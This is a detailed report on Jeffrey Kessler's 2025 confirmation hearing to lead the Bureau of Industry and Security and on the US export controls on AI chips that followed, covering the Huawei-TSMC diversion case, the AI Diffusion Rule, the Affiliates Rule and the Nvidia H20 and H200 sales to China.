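# Jeffrey Kessler's 2025 confirmation hearing and the senators' questions on AI chip export controls

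## The office, the nomination and the Senate vote

On 27 February 2025, the US Senate Banking Committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, the trade lawyer President Trump had nominated to run the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS, part of the Commerce Department, decides which AI chips may leave the United States and punishes companies that ship them without permission. The full Senate confirmed Kessler on 13 March by 54 votes to 45.

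### The Bureau and how a chip control works

The Bureau writes and enforces US controls on "dual-use" exports, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, and licenses those exports. The other duties of its head, the Under Secretary of Commerce for Industry and Security, include tariffs on national security grounds (under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law), surveys of the defense industrial base, and a program against risky foreign technology in American communications networks. Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the committee's senior Democrat, listed these duties in a letter to Kessler that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) released the day before the hearing. The Bureau's export powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which also lets certain committee leaders in Congress demand information about licenses.

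The export rules in force at the time of the hearing defined controlled AI chips mainly by "total processing performance", which is roughly the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Chips that scored 4,800 or more were controlled, as were some weaker chips with high performance for their area.

Sending a controlled item to a restricted destination requires an export license, which is government permission to supply a particular buyer or country. The requirement typically covers export from the United States, "reexport" from one foreign country to another, and transfer within a foreign country. For example, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a later rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, requires a license for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil,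 where the Bureau sees a raised risk that chips will be sent on to forbidden buyers. The rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States if they meet reporting requirements.

Other license requirements depend on the buyer. The Bureau's Entity List covers foreign organizations that may not receive controlled US items without a license. The Chinese technology company Huawei is on it, and the listing essentially bars Huawei from US goods and technology, Reuters reporter Karen Freifeld wrote on the day of the hearing. Because a listing applies only to the organizations named, a restricted firm can get around it by buying through a front company that hides the link between them.

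Most of the world's advanced chips are made outside the United States, so an ordinary export law would not cover them. If a foundry in Taiwan (a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs) uses American software or machinery to make a chip, the foreign direct product rule can place that chip under US control even though it never enters the United States. The foundry then needs a US license to sell it to a restricted customer. In his written answers after the hearing, Kessler called the rule an important tool that extends export controls to foreign-made products.

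ECRA, as passed in 2018, allows fines of up to $1 million and prison terms of up to 20 years for willful violations. The Bureau can also impose civil penalties of $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. By September 2026, the penalties companies paid had been rising, according to *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

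### The state of the controls in February 2025

Kessler's predecessor under President Biden, Alan Estevez, was a former Pentagon official who oversaw sweeping restrictions on semiconductors and the equipment to make them, ThePrint reported in January 2025. The restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China began in October 2022, and the Bureau tightened them a year later. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed a weaker model, the H20, to comply with the limits, and could still sell it in China when the committee met.

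The newest export control was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office. It required licenses for advanced AI chips worldwide, on terms that depended on the destination. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips with few limits. Licenses for China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo were likely to be refused. Most countries were in neither group and faced caps on how much computing power they could import. American cloud companies that wanted the rule's blanket permission to build data centers abroad had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

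Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it. On the day of the hearing that deadline was eleven weeks off, and the committee was therefore asking about a rule that existed on paper and had not yet changed anyone's shipments. (The Bureau never enforced it, and announced in May that it would rescind it.)

Two events on 20 January had made the subject urgent. The Chinese startup DeepSeek released R1, a model that nearly matched the best American systems, and the company's reports of low training costs alarmed Washington. Some observers took this as proof that the chip controls had failed, others as a reason to tighten them. According to the law blog Inside Global Tech, senators asked Howard Lutnick, the nominee for Commerce Secretary, about export controls in light of DeepSeek when he appeared before a different committee on 29 January. Also on 20 January, Trump signed a memorandum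 on trade policy that ordered a review of the export control system. A Bureau chief who took office during the review would have a large say in its result. Warren welcomed the review in her letter, on the understanding that it was meant to eliminate loopholes.

### The nominee

Kessler had worked mainly in trade law. He joined the law firm WilmerHale in 2011, left for two years in the first Trump administration, and returned in 2021, according to WilmerHale (2025). In government he was Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Enforcement and Compliance, a job that involved enforcing duties on subsidized or unfairly cheap imports and checking that other governments kept to their trade agreements. In private practice he represented American manufacturers in cases over chemicals, plastics, lumber and fertilizer, according to ExecutiveGov's *Jeffrey Kessler Confirmed as DOC Under Secretary for Industry,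 Security*. He also advised clients on sanctions and export controls. He therefore knew the Commerce Department well, but mostly its work on imports.

Trump sent the nomination to the Senate on 3 February. Export Compliance Daily's *Trade Lawyer, Former Commerce Official Nominated to Lead BIS* reported that neither Kessler nor the White House had responded to its requests for comment.

### Warren's letter

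Warren wrote to Kessler on 26 February with 22 numbered questions, many with sub-parts. She asked him to be ready to answer them at the hearing and to reply in writing before any committee vote. The letter was more favorable to export controls than to the administration. Warren argued that the controls had bipartisan support and that companies had too often delayed or diluted them. She wanted the AI Diffusion Rule strengthened and the H20 restricted. Reuters' *Democratic senator urges Trump Commerce nominee to take hard line on China* (2025) highlighted DeepSeek as her reason for seeking tougher rules.

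Her main worry was that President Trump would again give up export controls in exchange for short-term deals, and she urged Kessler to resist. In his first term, she wrote, Trump had restored access to American technology for ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, at Xi Jinping's request, and had ordered the Bureau to license jet engine sales to a company owned by the Chinese military.

One exchange concerned Kessler's own record. During the first Trump term, the Commerce Department exempted some importers from the steel and aluminum tariffs, and its Inspector General found the exemption process "neither transparent nor objective". That finding came from a 2018 review, before Kessler joined the department, but Warren pointed out that he became integral to the process after arriving in 2019 and that a 2021 report still found it lacking in transparency. Kessler replied in writing that he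 had not encountered rampant corruption there.

### The hearing

Kessler testified alongside three other nominees: Stephen Miran, for chair of the Council of Economic Advisers; William Pulte, for the agency that oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac; and Jonathan McKernan, for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which polices lenders. Each senator had one five-minute round to question all four. In *Opening Statement*, Warren (2025) calculated that this averaged 75 seconds per nominee.

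If all 24 committee members had used their full five minutes and divided the time evenly among the nominees, Kessler would have faced about half an hour of questioning, including his own answers. That is very little for a portfolio running from chip smuggling to tariffs, and it left senators almost no room to press him after a vague reply. Most of the detail had to go into written questions, which allow no immediate follow-up. Warren said that she would submit many, and asked that no nominee come to a vote until the answers were complete. The committee kept the format, and a month later, in another *Opening Statement* (2025), she objected to having 80 seconds per nominee.

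Warren used most of her opening time to discuss the CFPB, which the administration was then trying to shut down, and said that it deserved an entire hearing. She discussed Kessler's nomination in one sentence, calling the job a key national security position.

The chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, argued that all four nominees would help the economy recover from the Biden years. In three sentences on Kessler, printed in his office's *Scott Highlights Need to Confirm Trump Administration Nominees*, he said that China had advanced rapidly under Biden in technologies that support its military, and that Kessler's experience in trade and national security policy would help to strengthen supply chains and keep the United States ahead. He did not address Warren's point about time. Neither Scott nor Warren mentioned AI chips in their opening remarks. The subject came up later in the senators'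 questions, including one about reports that chips from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC had reached Huawei.

In his opening statement (*Prepared Statement of Jeffrey I. Kessler*, 2025), Kessler told the committee that China was catching up in artificial intelligence, quantum computing, hypersonics and other fields. He said Congress had given the Bureau powerful authorities in ECRA and the Bureau had been working to use them, "but it must do much more." He promised to make full use of those authorities and called for enforcement strong enough to deter violations. He also spoke of working with allies and of the Bureau's powers beyond export controls.

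Kessler also said the Bureau should take "a balanced approach" and avoid burdening American companies and workers "with overly complex rules". This aim can be compatible with the first, since a simple rule is often easier to enforce than an intricate one. The two can also conflict, as with the AI Diffusion Rule, which was both the broadest chip control on the books and one of the most complicated. Warren had asked in her letter whether there should be any "balance" at all between national security and the cost to industry, and had put the word in quotation marks. Kessler did not make clear in his statement how he would choose between the two aims, and he named no chip, company or particular rule that he would change.

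### The votes

Within the week, Kessler responded in writing to more than 40 numbered questions from Warren alone, and in many replies he promised to review the matter once in office. Export Compliance Daily's *Kessler Confirmed to Lead BIS* (2025) referred to "a host of reviews", including one of whether the Bureau needed new powers from Congress.

The committee approved him on 6 March by 13 votes to 11, with every Republican in favor and every Democrat against. Warren opposed all four nominees, in part because each had "failed to provide meaningful responses" to her written questions, according to Roll Call's *Senate Banking backs McKernan's nomination for CFPB director* (2025). She also cited substantive reservations, but the examples in that report concerned McKernan and Pulte. The objection on record to Kessler in particular is that his answers were thin. Scott urged approval, calling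 Kessler pivotal to countering the Chinese Communist Party, in remarks published in the Senate Banking Committee's *Banking Committee Advances Key Economic, Financial Regulator Nominees* (2025). Two Democrats, Ruben Gallego of Arizona and Angela Alsobrooks of Maryland, supported Pulte in committee but not Kessler, and both later voted against Kessler on the floor.

The nomination reached the full Senate with the committee's recommendation and a standard condition that the nominee commit to testify when Senate committees ask. A cloture motion signed by seventeen Republicans followed on 11 March. Cloture is the procedure by which the Senate limits debate and forces a vote. The next day, the Senate agreed that any debate after cloture would end at 4:30 p.m., according to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025).

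On 13 March the Senate voted 54 to 45 to invoke cloture on Kessler's nomination. The time that followed was formally for debate on Kessler, but in the Congressional Record (2025) it opens with Tim Kaine of Virginia speaking about a stopgap spending bill and Mazie Hirono of Hawaii about job cuts at the Fish and Wildlife Service. Government funding was due to run out the next day.

The confirmation vote produced the same totals, 54 to 45. The Congressional Record's *Vote on Kessler Nomination* (2025) lists all 53 Republicans and one Democrat, Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, in favor. The 45 votes against came from Democrats and the two independents who caucus with them; Tammy Duckworth of Illinois was absent. The Senate had confirmed Kessler unanimously to his earlier post in the first Trump term. The change is striking, but it is weak evidence of a disagreement over chips, because the Senate had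 confirmed Miran the day before by nearly the same vote, 53 to 46.

Kessler took the oath the same day, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Hon. Jeffrey Kessler*. The law firm Buchanan told clients in *Senate Confirms New Leader of BIS* that the Bureau he took over had apparently stopped deciding license applications in February and had issued no official guidance since.

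## Enforcement: chips made for Huawei and the use of front companies

### How TSMC's chips reached Huawei

When senators asked Kessler about enforcement, they had a recent example in reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, had made hundreds of thousands of chips that went to Huawei, a company on the Entity List. According to *Report of TSMC chips that went to Huawei 'huge concern'* (Freifeld, 2025), the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's 910B in October 2024 and found a TSMC chip inside. The 910B was widely seen as the most advanced AI processor that any Chinese company was mass-producing. The TSMC chip matched one belonging to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, and in November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to halt further shipments to Chinese customers.

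Later estimates of the scale were higher. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Kessler in August 2026 that Huawei had obtained millions of TSMC chips through Sophgo in 2023 and 2024. He put the value of the silicon wafers at roughly $500 million and took both figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis (House Select Committee on China, 2026).

Huawei could not have placed the order in its own name, because under the foreign direct product rule TSMC would have needed a US license to supply it. A front company that is not on the Entity List can pose as the customer instead. It submits the chip design as its own and may lie about the specifications so the chip appears to fall below the performance limits for controlled AI chips. The foundry ships the finished wafers to the front company, which passes the chips to the listed firm to build into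 its own processors. According to Moolenaar, Sophgo ordered the wafers as if for its own products and diverted them to Huawei.

Although Sophgo placed the order, the scheme breaks the license requirement that comes with Huawei's listing, because a controlled item has reached Huawei without a license. If the chip is powerful enough to count as a controlled AI chip, sending it to China without a license also breaks the chip controls. The foundry's share of the blame is less clear. TSMC told Reuters the day before the hearing that it was "a law-abiding company" and had not supplied Huawei since September 2020.

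### What Kessler said at the hearing

"This is obviously a huge concern," Kessler told the committee, according to Freifeld. He said strong enforcement was critical and the Bureau should use "the full scope of enforcement and penalty authorities that it has". Buchanan reported that he also said, in remarks about staffing, "We need muscular enforcement of these rules to make them effective." Neither Freifeld nor Buchanan named the senator who had asked.

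Kessler and Warren agreed on the principle. In the letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) released before the hearing, Warren complained that several reported violations had gone unaddressed, which she said damaged American credibility and would embolden adversaries. Her examples were the TSMC case and a report that SMIC, China's leading foundry, may have broken US rules to make a chip for Huawei. In the remarks that Freifeld and Buchanan quoted, Kessler discussed the Bureau's powers in general but did not say what he would do about TSMC, Sophgo or SMIC.

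### The written answers

Warren's written questions were more specific. Six were about enforcement, and the table summarizes four of them, based on the answers that the Senate Banking Committee published. The other two were about the Bureau's resources.

| No. | Warren's question | Kessler's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | How would he send a message to would-be violators? | He will ensure "aggressive" enforcement, and the Bureau will consider the maximum penalties "in appropriate cases" | Commitment, with room for judgment on penalties |
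| 15 | Will he review end-use controls (license rules based on what a buyer will do with an item), licensing policies and due diligence requirements? | He will review the issue | Promise of a review |
| 17 | Is it a problem that listed firms such as Huawei and SMIC keep buying US technology through aliases? | He will review the issue | No opinion given |
| 17a | Will he add more front companies to the Entity List? | He intends to consider it, especially for firms related to those already listed | Promise to consider |
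| 17b | Will he look at listing all subsidiaries and affiliates automatically? | He intends to review how the Bureau compiles the list and consider ways to make it more effective | Promise of a review |
| 18 | Did Huawei and SMIC break US law by producing 7-nanometer chips with US technology, and if so will he revoke their remaining licenses? | He will "refrain from prejudging" but commits to review the case, including existing licenses | Declined to prejudge; promise of a review |

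Some of these replies are less evasive than they look. In question 15, Warren asked only for a review, and she got one. The reply to question 17 is harder to defend, because Kessler had told the committee that chips reaching Huawei were a huge concern, yet he would not say in writing whether it was a problem that Huawei and others bought technology through aliases.

Question 18 concerned chips that SMIC had made for Huawei with a fairly advanced manufacturing process. Kessler's caution is defensible, because an official who may have to decide on a penalty should not give a verdict before seeing the evidence. But David Peters, Trump's choice to run export enforcement at the Bureau, simply answered "Yes" to a similar question a few months later. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Nominee, Advanced by Senate Panel, Commits to 'Vigorous' Enforcement* (2025) contrasted his answer with Kessler's. The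 committee still approved Peters by 13 votes to 11, the same margin as Kessler.

### Penalties since the hearing

Kessler's answer on penalties has held up best of the four. In March 2025 he told Bureau staff at a closed-door meeting that he wanted to significantly increase enforcement against China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Industry Preparing for Tighter China Restrictions, Penalties as Questions Surround BIS Policy* (2025).

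Sixteen months later, he reported the results to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Kessler (2026) argued in *FY27 BIS Budget* that penalties before the Trump administration had been "anemic" and that too many businesses had treated export controls as a cost of doing business. The Bureau imposed $16 million in penalties in 2024 and $324 million in 2025, about twenty times as much. He said that by mid-July 2026, its administrative penalties for the year were already double those of 2025.

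Kessler named three civil cases from the previous twelve months:

- Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, agreed to a $252 million settlement over equipment that it had illegally shipped through another country.
- Cadence Design Systems, an American company, received a $95 million penalty for illegal exports of software for designing chips.
- Bosch, the German engineering group, settled for $36 million in a case about microelectronics and automotive software that went to a company on the Entity List.

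He did not break down the 2025 total, and these cases cannot all be part of it, because they add up to $383 million. The annual totals evidently depend on a few large settlements, since the one with Applied Materials is nearly sixteen times all the penalties the Bureau imposed in 2024. The totals are good evidence that the Bureau now punishes large companies severely, including American ones, but much weaker evidence that it catches more violators.

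As Kessler described them, none of the three cases involved AI chips. The closest match to the senators' concern was a criminal case in which Bureau agents helped obtain an indictment of three people over a multibillion-dollar scheme to divert servers containing advanced chips through Southeast Asia.

Kessler did not mention TSMC, Huawei or SMIC in his prepared testimony. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more, and Moolenaar was still calling a $1 billion penalty "potential" in August 2026, almost eighteen months after the hearing. If Moolenaar's estimate of the wafers' value is right, that figure is consistent with ECRA's maximum penalty of twice the value of the transaction.

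For smaller transactions, the maximum fine under ECRA was far lower, at about $374,000 per violation. The law on military exports allowed up to $1.2 million. Peters has argued that ECRA's fines are "not enough to punish and deter bad actors", as The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls* reported. CSIS noted in September 2026 that pending legislation could raise the fines. It also found that government training and outreach for exporters had slowed as penalties rose, which leaves companies more dependent on their own compliance staff to avoid mistakes.

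### The affiliates rule

Warren called the Bureau's use of the Entity List "whack-a-mole". When the Bureau lists a company, the company buys through another firm, which the Bureau then has to find and list too. She proposed covering subsidiaries and affiliates automatically.

The idea had support among Kessler's future colleagues. Landon Heid, the nominee to run the Bureau's licensing side, told lawmakers in April 2025 that he favored an ownership threshold like the Treasury Department's "50% rule" for sanctions, Export Compliance Daily reported. When Warren asked Peters whether he would extend listings automatically, he promised only to keep the list effective against diversion.

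On 30 September 2025 the Bureau published the Affiliates Rule, which did roughly what Warren had asked. It extended the license requirements for listed companies to any firm at least 50 percent owned by them, even if the Bureau had not named it. This went well beyond Kessler's written promise to review the list and "consider" improvements.

The affiliates rule was in effect for about six weeks before the Bureau suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025. Legis1, a political news service, tied the suspension to the agreement that Trump and Xi had reached in Busan, South Korea. Days before the year was up, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which Kessler signed, extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The notice contains no policy reason for the extension, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains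 breathing room* (2026) linked it to the trade truce. As of early December 2026, a subsidiary of a listed company is again free of the listing unless the Bureau names it or another control applies.

Even if the rule had been in force, its ownership test would have covered Huawei's subsidiaries but not firms that bought on Huawei's behalf and in which it had no declared stake. A company willing to lie to a foundry about its chips may also hide its owners.

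### Additions to the Entity List

While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, the Bureau has to rely on listing companies one at a time, a method Warren had criticized. In his answer to question 17a, Kessler had said he intended to consider new listings. At the July 2026 hearing, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the Commerce Department had listed no Chinese company since the previous October. That was the longest gap in more than a decade, according to Wang and LaMattina in *US Lawmakers Press Trump Administration on AI Chip Exports to China*.

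The pause was apparently deliberate. Wang and LaMattina cited a June 2026 Reuters report that the government had delayed listing DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as national security risks. Sources told Reuters that the administration wanted to avoid tensions with Beijing. If so, the delay was due to trade diplomacy, over which the head of the Bureau has limited control.

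In November 2026 the dispute spread to the cabinet. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Treasury, State and Defense departments had for months favored listing Megaspeed, a Southeast Asian company with links to Nvidia, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). He criticized the delays and said that Commerce controlled the process, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Calls Out Commerce Over Megaspeed Scandal as Nvidia Faces Congressional Scrutiny* (2026). This makes the Megaspeed delay harder to explain by diplomacy, since by Bessent's account three other departments were ready to act.

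Ten days later, International Business Times' *US Blacklists Nvidia-Linked Firm Over China Chip Fears* (2026) reported that Washington had restricted Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies amid suspicions that AI chips were being diverted to China. Lawmakers asked why it had taken so long. The listings fit Kessler's promise to consider adding front companies, but they came twenty months into his tenure. They also did not address Meeks' complaint about Chinese companies, since all seven firms are Southeast Asian.

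### The rule that makes foundries check their customers

The government can list a front company only after someone has identified it. The Biden administration tried to stop orders from front companies earlier, at the foundry, with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule of January 2025. It requires foundries to presume that any chip made with a 16-nanometer or more advanced process is a restricted AI chip that needs an export license. Companies that package and test chips must presume the same. The exceptions depend largely on checks of the chip and its designer. The rule shifted the burden of proof. Before it, Moolenaar wrote, Chinese companies and their fronts could lie to a chipmaker about a chip's specifications and final user.

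The foundry rule determines which chips count as restricted, but its weakness is that the worldwide license requirement for those chips came from the AI Diffusion Rule. Once the Bureau gave up that rule in May 2025, a foundry could conclude that it no longer needed a license to send restricted chips to a customer in, say, Malaysia or Singapore, and so no longer had to do the checks that would excuse it from getting one. Sales to customers in China still required a license, but a Chinese company could set up a front company elsewhere.

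The Bureau closed a related gap on 31 May 2026 with guidance that sales of advanced chips, such as Nvidia's, to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in third countries require a license. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, pointed out that front companies could still order custom chips from a foundry (Nellis, 2026, *US lawmakers urge tighter rules on contract chipmakers*). On 8 June Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked Kessler to address custom chips directly. They warned that the gap would undermine every other restriction on China's access to computing power.

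Representative Young Kim raised the problem with Kessler in person on 14 July, citing the Huawei case as an example. He replied that it "would absolutely be a violation" for a foundry to provide advanced AI chips to a front company for a firm in "country group D5", the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.

Three days later, Warren wrote in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that Kessler had failed to confirm that the Bureau was enforcing the worldwide license requirement. Without it, she argued, the country was back in the circumstances that had let Huawei obtain its chips. She also demanded licensing records and noted that the Bureau had uploaded answers to common questions in June under a file name beginning with "fdd", the initials of the foundry rule, then later renamed the file. Politico had reported that month that the Commerce Department dropped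 tighter guidance for chipmakers. Both details suggest that officials had at least considered dealing with the gap.

Even if Kessler's statement is correct, it does not answer Warren's objection. He described what the law forbids, while she wanted to know what a foundry must do before it ships chips. Supplying Huawei through a front company was already illegal in 2023 and 2024, but TSMC still filled Sophgo's orders because the buyer had concealed that the chips were for Huawei. The Bureau wrote the foundry rule to make chipmakers check for this.

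It is unclear how much harm the gap has done. Warren cited a Politico report that it might be letting unknown quantities of advanced chips reach China, but she did not identify a shipment. Moolenaar, writing on 6 August, treated the problem as an ambiguity in the rules. To his committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had kept following the foundry rule, and many in the industry believed that the license requirement still applied. He feared that a foundry might adopt the looser reading or invoke it to avoid a future penalty. He proposed that the Bureau either issue guidance confirming the requirement or formally repeal the AI Diffusion Rule and write a separate license requirement for foundries. He also asked whether the Bureau had found any diversion caused by foundries not following the rule.

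The Bureau changed the foundry provisions again in its chip rule of 19 November 2026, narrowing the ways to overcome the presumption when a chip's designer lacks approved or authorized status, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

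## Which chips may be sold: Nvidia, China and the AI Diffusion Rule

### Warren's requests

Warren's letter, which the Senate Banking Committee published, also covered which chips American companies should be allowed to sell. She wanted controls that would deny China the chips and machinery for advanced AI, draw undecided countries toward the United States and keep the most advanced AI development at home. She therefore asked Kessler to preserve the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement, and pressed him on its condition that American cloud companies keep half their AI computing power in the United States. She also wanted limits on Nvidia's H20, tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, and comprehensive controls on ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese maker of the memory chips that AI processors need.

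Warren raised the H20 and CXMT in her letter but included neither in the list of questions at the end, which covered equipment, the AI Diffusion Rule and the 50 percent condition. In the longer set of written questions that Kessler answered after the hearing, she added CXMT and remote access to American technology. She again did not ask about the H20, and Kessler did not mention it in his written answers to her.

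### What came up aloud

The published record does not show senators asking Kessler aloud about Nvidia's sales to China. The opening statements by Kessler, Scott and Warren do not mention the company, and Freifeld reported questions about the TSMC chips, enforcement and general export control policy. These documents are not a transcript, so a brief exchange may have gone unreported.

The AI Diffusion Rule came up at the hearing. In one written answer, Kessler referred back to the "concerns" he had expressed there about the rule, and in another to his view that the Bureau must be nimble and keep pace with adversaries.

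### The written answers

The table summarizes his replies on chips and on pressure from Beijing, as the Senate Banking Committee published them.

| No. | Warren's question | Kessler's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Would he ever consider relaxing controls on a technology like semiconductors, or taking a company off the Entity List, at Xi Jinping's behest? | "No." |
| 19 | How would he reinforce controls on chipmaking equipment? | He agrees that they are important and will consider ways to enhance them |
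| 20 | Should export controls restrict the spread of AI technology, including the most advanced chips? | They should keep cutting-edge AI from adversaries, but he has concerns about the AI Diffusion Rule and will consider "more effective, less burdensome ways" |
| 21 | Should export controls help to keep the US ahead in AI, including by maintaining computing infrastructure at home? | "Yes." |
| 21a | Will he keep the 50 percent requirement? | He favors policies that "incentivize" computing infrastructure in the US and will review the controls |
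| 21b | Will he rigorously review license applications from states such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates? | All applications should get a rigorous and objective review |
| 22 | Will he update the chip and equipment controls at least once a year? | The Bureau should update them "on a regular basis" |
| 23 | Will he consider listing CXMT and applying the foreign direct product rule to it? | He will not prejudge, but will review the issue |
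| 25 | If a company may not ship software to a Chinese firm, should that firm be able to log in to a US computer and use it there? | He will review the Bureau's work on remote access and consider further steps |

The firmest of these answers was Kessler's "No" to Warren, but she had asked only about easing controls at Xi's request. He remained free to ease them for commercial reasons or because President Trump told him to.

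In answer 21a he proposed an incentive instead of a requirement, effectively declining to commit to the 50 percent condition. He responded more favorably on equipment, crediting the first Trump administration's controls on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns, with slowing China's chip industry. However, he named no new measure. The review of CXMT had produced no listing by June 2026.

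### The argument over the AI Diffusion Rule

Kessler's concerns about the rule were common among Republicans. In April 2025 seven Republican senators, led by Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick to withdraw it and propose an alternative before companies had to comply. In their letter, which Senator Roger Wicker's office published in *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), they accepted the restrictions on China but objected to the treatment of other countries. Even the 18 countries in the top tier had to meet burdensome conditions, and Israel was in the middle tier, which faced caps. The senators argued that companies would struggle to comply with the rule and that the government would find it even harder to enforce.

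They also thought the rule would backfire. Buyers who could not get enough American chips would turn to cheap Chinese ones, and technology companies in those countries might develop their own chips and software, beyond the reach of US controls. Ricketts made the same argument at Landon Heid's confirmation hearing in April, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Nominee Suggests 50 Rule for Entity List* (2025). He said the rule would constrain about 150 countries. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, put the middle tier at about 120.

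The strength of this objection depends on whether China had chips to sell, and Kessler soon gave evidence that it had few. He told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make just 200,000 Ascend AI chips that year and would deliver most of them within China, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). If he was right, a country that had reached its cap on American chips could not have bought many from Huawei in 2025. He also warned that China was catching up quickly, so the senators' argument may be stronger over a longer period.

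The main argument for the rule was that its license requirement applied worldwide, so smugglers could not escape the controls by routing chips through a new country. The 50 percent condition was meant to stop American companies from moving their largest AI data centers abroad.

By the summer the two sides were closer than they had been at the hearing. On 31 July Warren and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican on the same committee, wrote to Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio that critics had "rightfully" called the rule overly complicated and burdensome. The senators wanted a replacement that would keep the center of gravity for AI infrastructure in the United States and impose strong security requirements on facilities overseas, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Senators Warren and Rounds Call on Secretary Lutnick and Secretary Rubio* (2025). Warren had asked Kessler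 in February to strengthen the rule, but the administration had since abandoned it, and she was trying to save the parts that mattered most to her.

### How the rule ended

At a Senate hearing in early May 2025, Ted Cruz of Texas said that Trump had confirmed his plan to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, according to TechTarget's *Trump targets AI diffusion rule as big tech talks AI race*. The Bureau announced the plan on 13 May, two days before the rule was due to take effect, the law firm Crowell & Moring (2025) wrote in *BIS Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*. Kessler told the Bureau's enforcement staff not to enforce the rule, and the Bureau promised a replacement.

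Kessler had already told senators in Answer 20 that he disliked the rule and would look for something less burdensome. The replacement took much longer. In June 2025 a Bureau official, Tim Mooney, was still calling the future of the rule the "big question", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Still Discussing Replacement for AI Diffusion* (2025). The Bureau did not formally repeal the rule until 19 November 2026, eighteen months after the announcement. Until then, the worldwide license requirement remained in the regulations, although the Bureau had said it would not enforce it. That left the status of other controls uncertain, including the foundry control that had troubled Warren and Moolenaar.

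### The H20

Within weeks of Kessler's arrival, the administration began requiring a license to sell the H20 in China, as Nvidia disclosed in mid-April 2025. Warren had again urged Lutnick to act that month.

The H20 scores about 2,400 on the Bureau's measure of total processing performance, half the control threshold. But it moves data to and from memory very quickly, which makes it well suited to inference, or running an AI model once it has been trained. Warren had singled it out in her letter as a powerful inference chip for this reason.

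The restriction lasted about three months. In July Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licenses, and in August Trump confirmed that the company would give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Lutnick linked the reversal to a deal with China over rare-earth magnets, and Treasury Secretary Bessent called the H20 a negotiating chip in the trade talks. Lutnick also argued that it was better for Chinese developers to depend on American technology than to build their own. In late July, senior Senate Democrats, including Warren, wrote to Lutnick that the reversal posed serious risks to national security.

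China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July over alleged security risks in the H20, and the authorities discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

### The H200

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 percent going to the US government. The H200 scores about 15,800 on the Bureau's measure, more than six times the H20's score and over three times the control threshold. Nvidia still could not sell its newer Blackwell chips there.

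The Bureau put the decision into its regulations in January 2026. Until then it had presumed that it would refuse a license for a chip of this power. Under the new policy it would consider each application on its merits, subject to several conditions:

- The exporter had to show that sales to China would not reduce the supply to American customers.
- Shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half of the volume sold in the United States.
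- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.
- The buyer had to have procedures to keep the chips from military users and other forbidden customers.

Trump said the sales would support American jobs and manufacturing. His officials also argued, as they had over the H20, that the sales would keep Chinese developers on American technology and deprive Huawei of customers it needed to grow.

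Critics replied that computing power was the main American advantage in AI and that the government was selling it. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that China has excellent engineers and enormous energy resources, but that computing power is likely to be the deciding factor. He said China's best AI chips were much less capable than America's and falling further behind, in large part because of export controls.

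Kessler's estimate of Huawei's output favors the critics of selling H200s to China. The case for selling assumes that H200s would replace Huawei chips. If Huawei can make only a few hundred thousand chips a year and has buyers for all of them, most H200s would add to China's computing power instead. The administration's argument becomes stronger as Huawei makes more chips and has to compete for customers.

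China again discouraged purchases. In January 2026 its customs officials reportedly told agents that H200s could not enter the country, and the government told companies to buy them only when necessary. On 14 July 2026, at the House hearing on the Bureau's budget, Kessler gave the first official confirmation that shipments had begun. The Bureau had approved roughly $10 billion in licenses, but he said only a very small quantity had shipped, Legis1 reported. By then, the policy had therefore given China far less computing power than its critics feared and had done little to keep Chinese developers on American chips.

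### Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad

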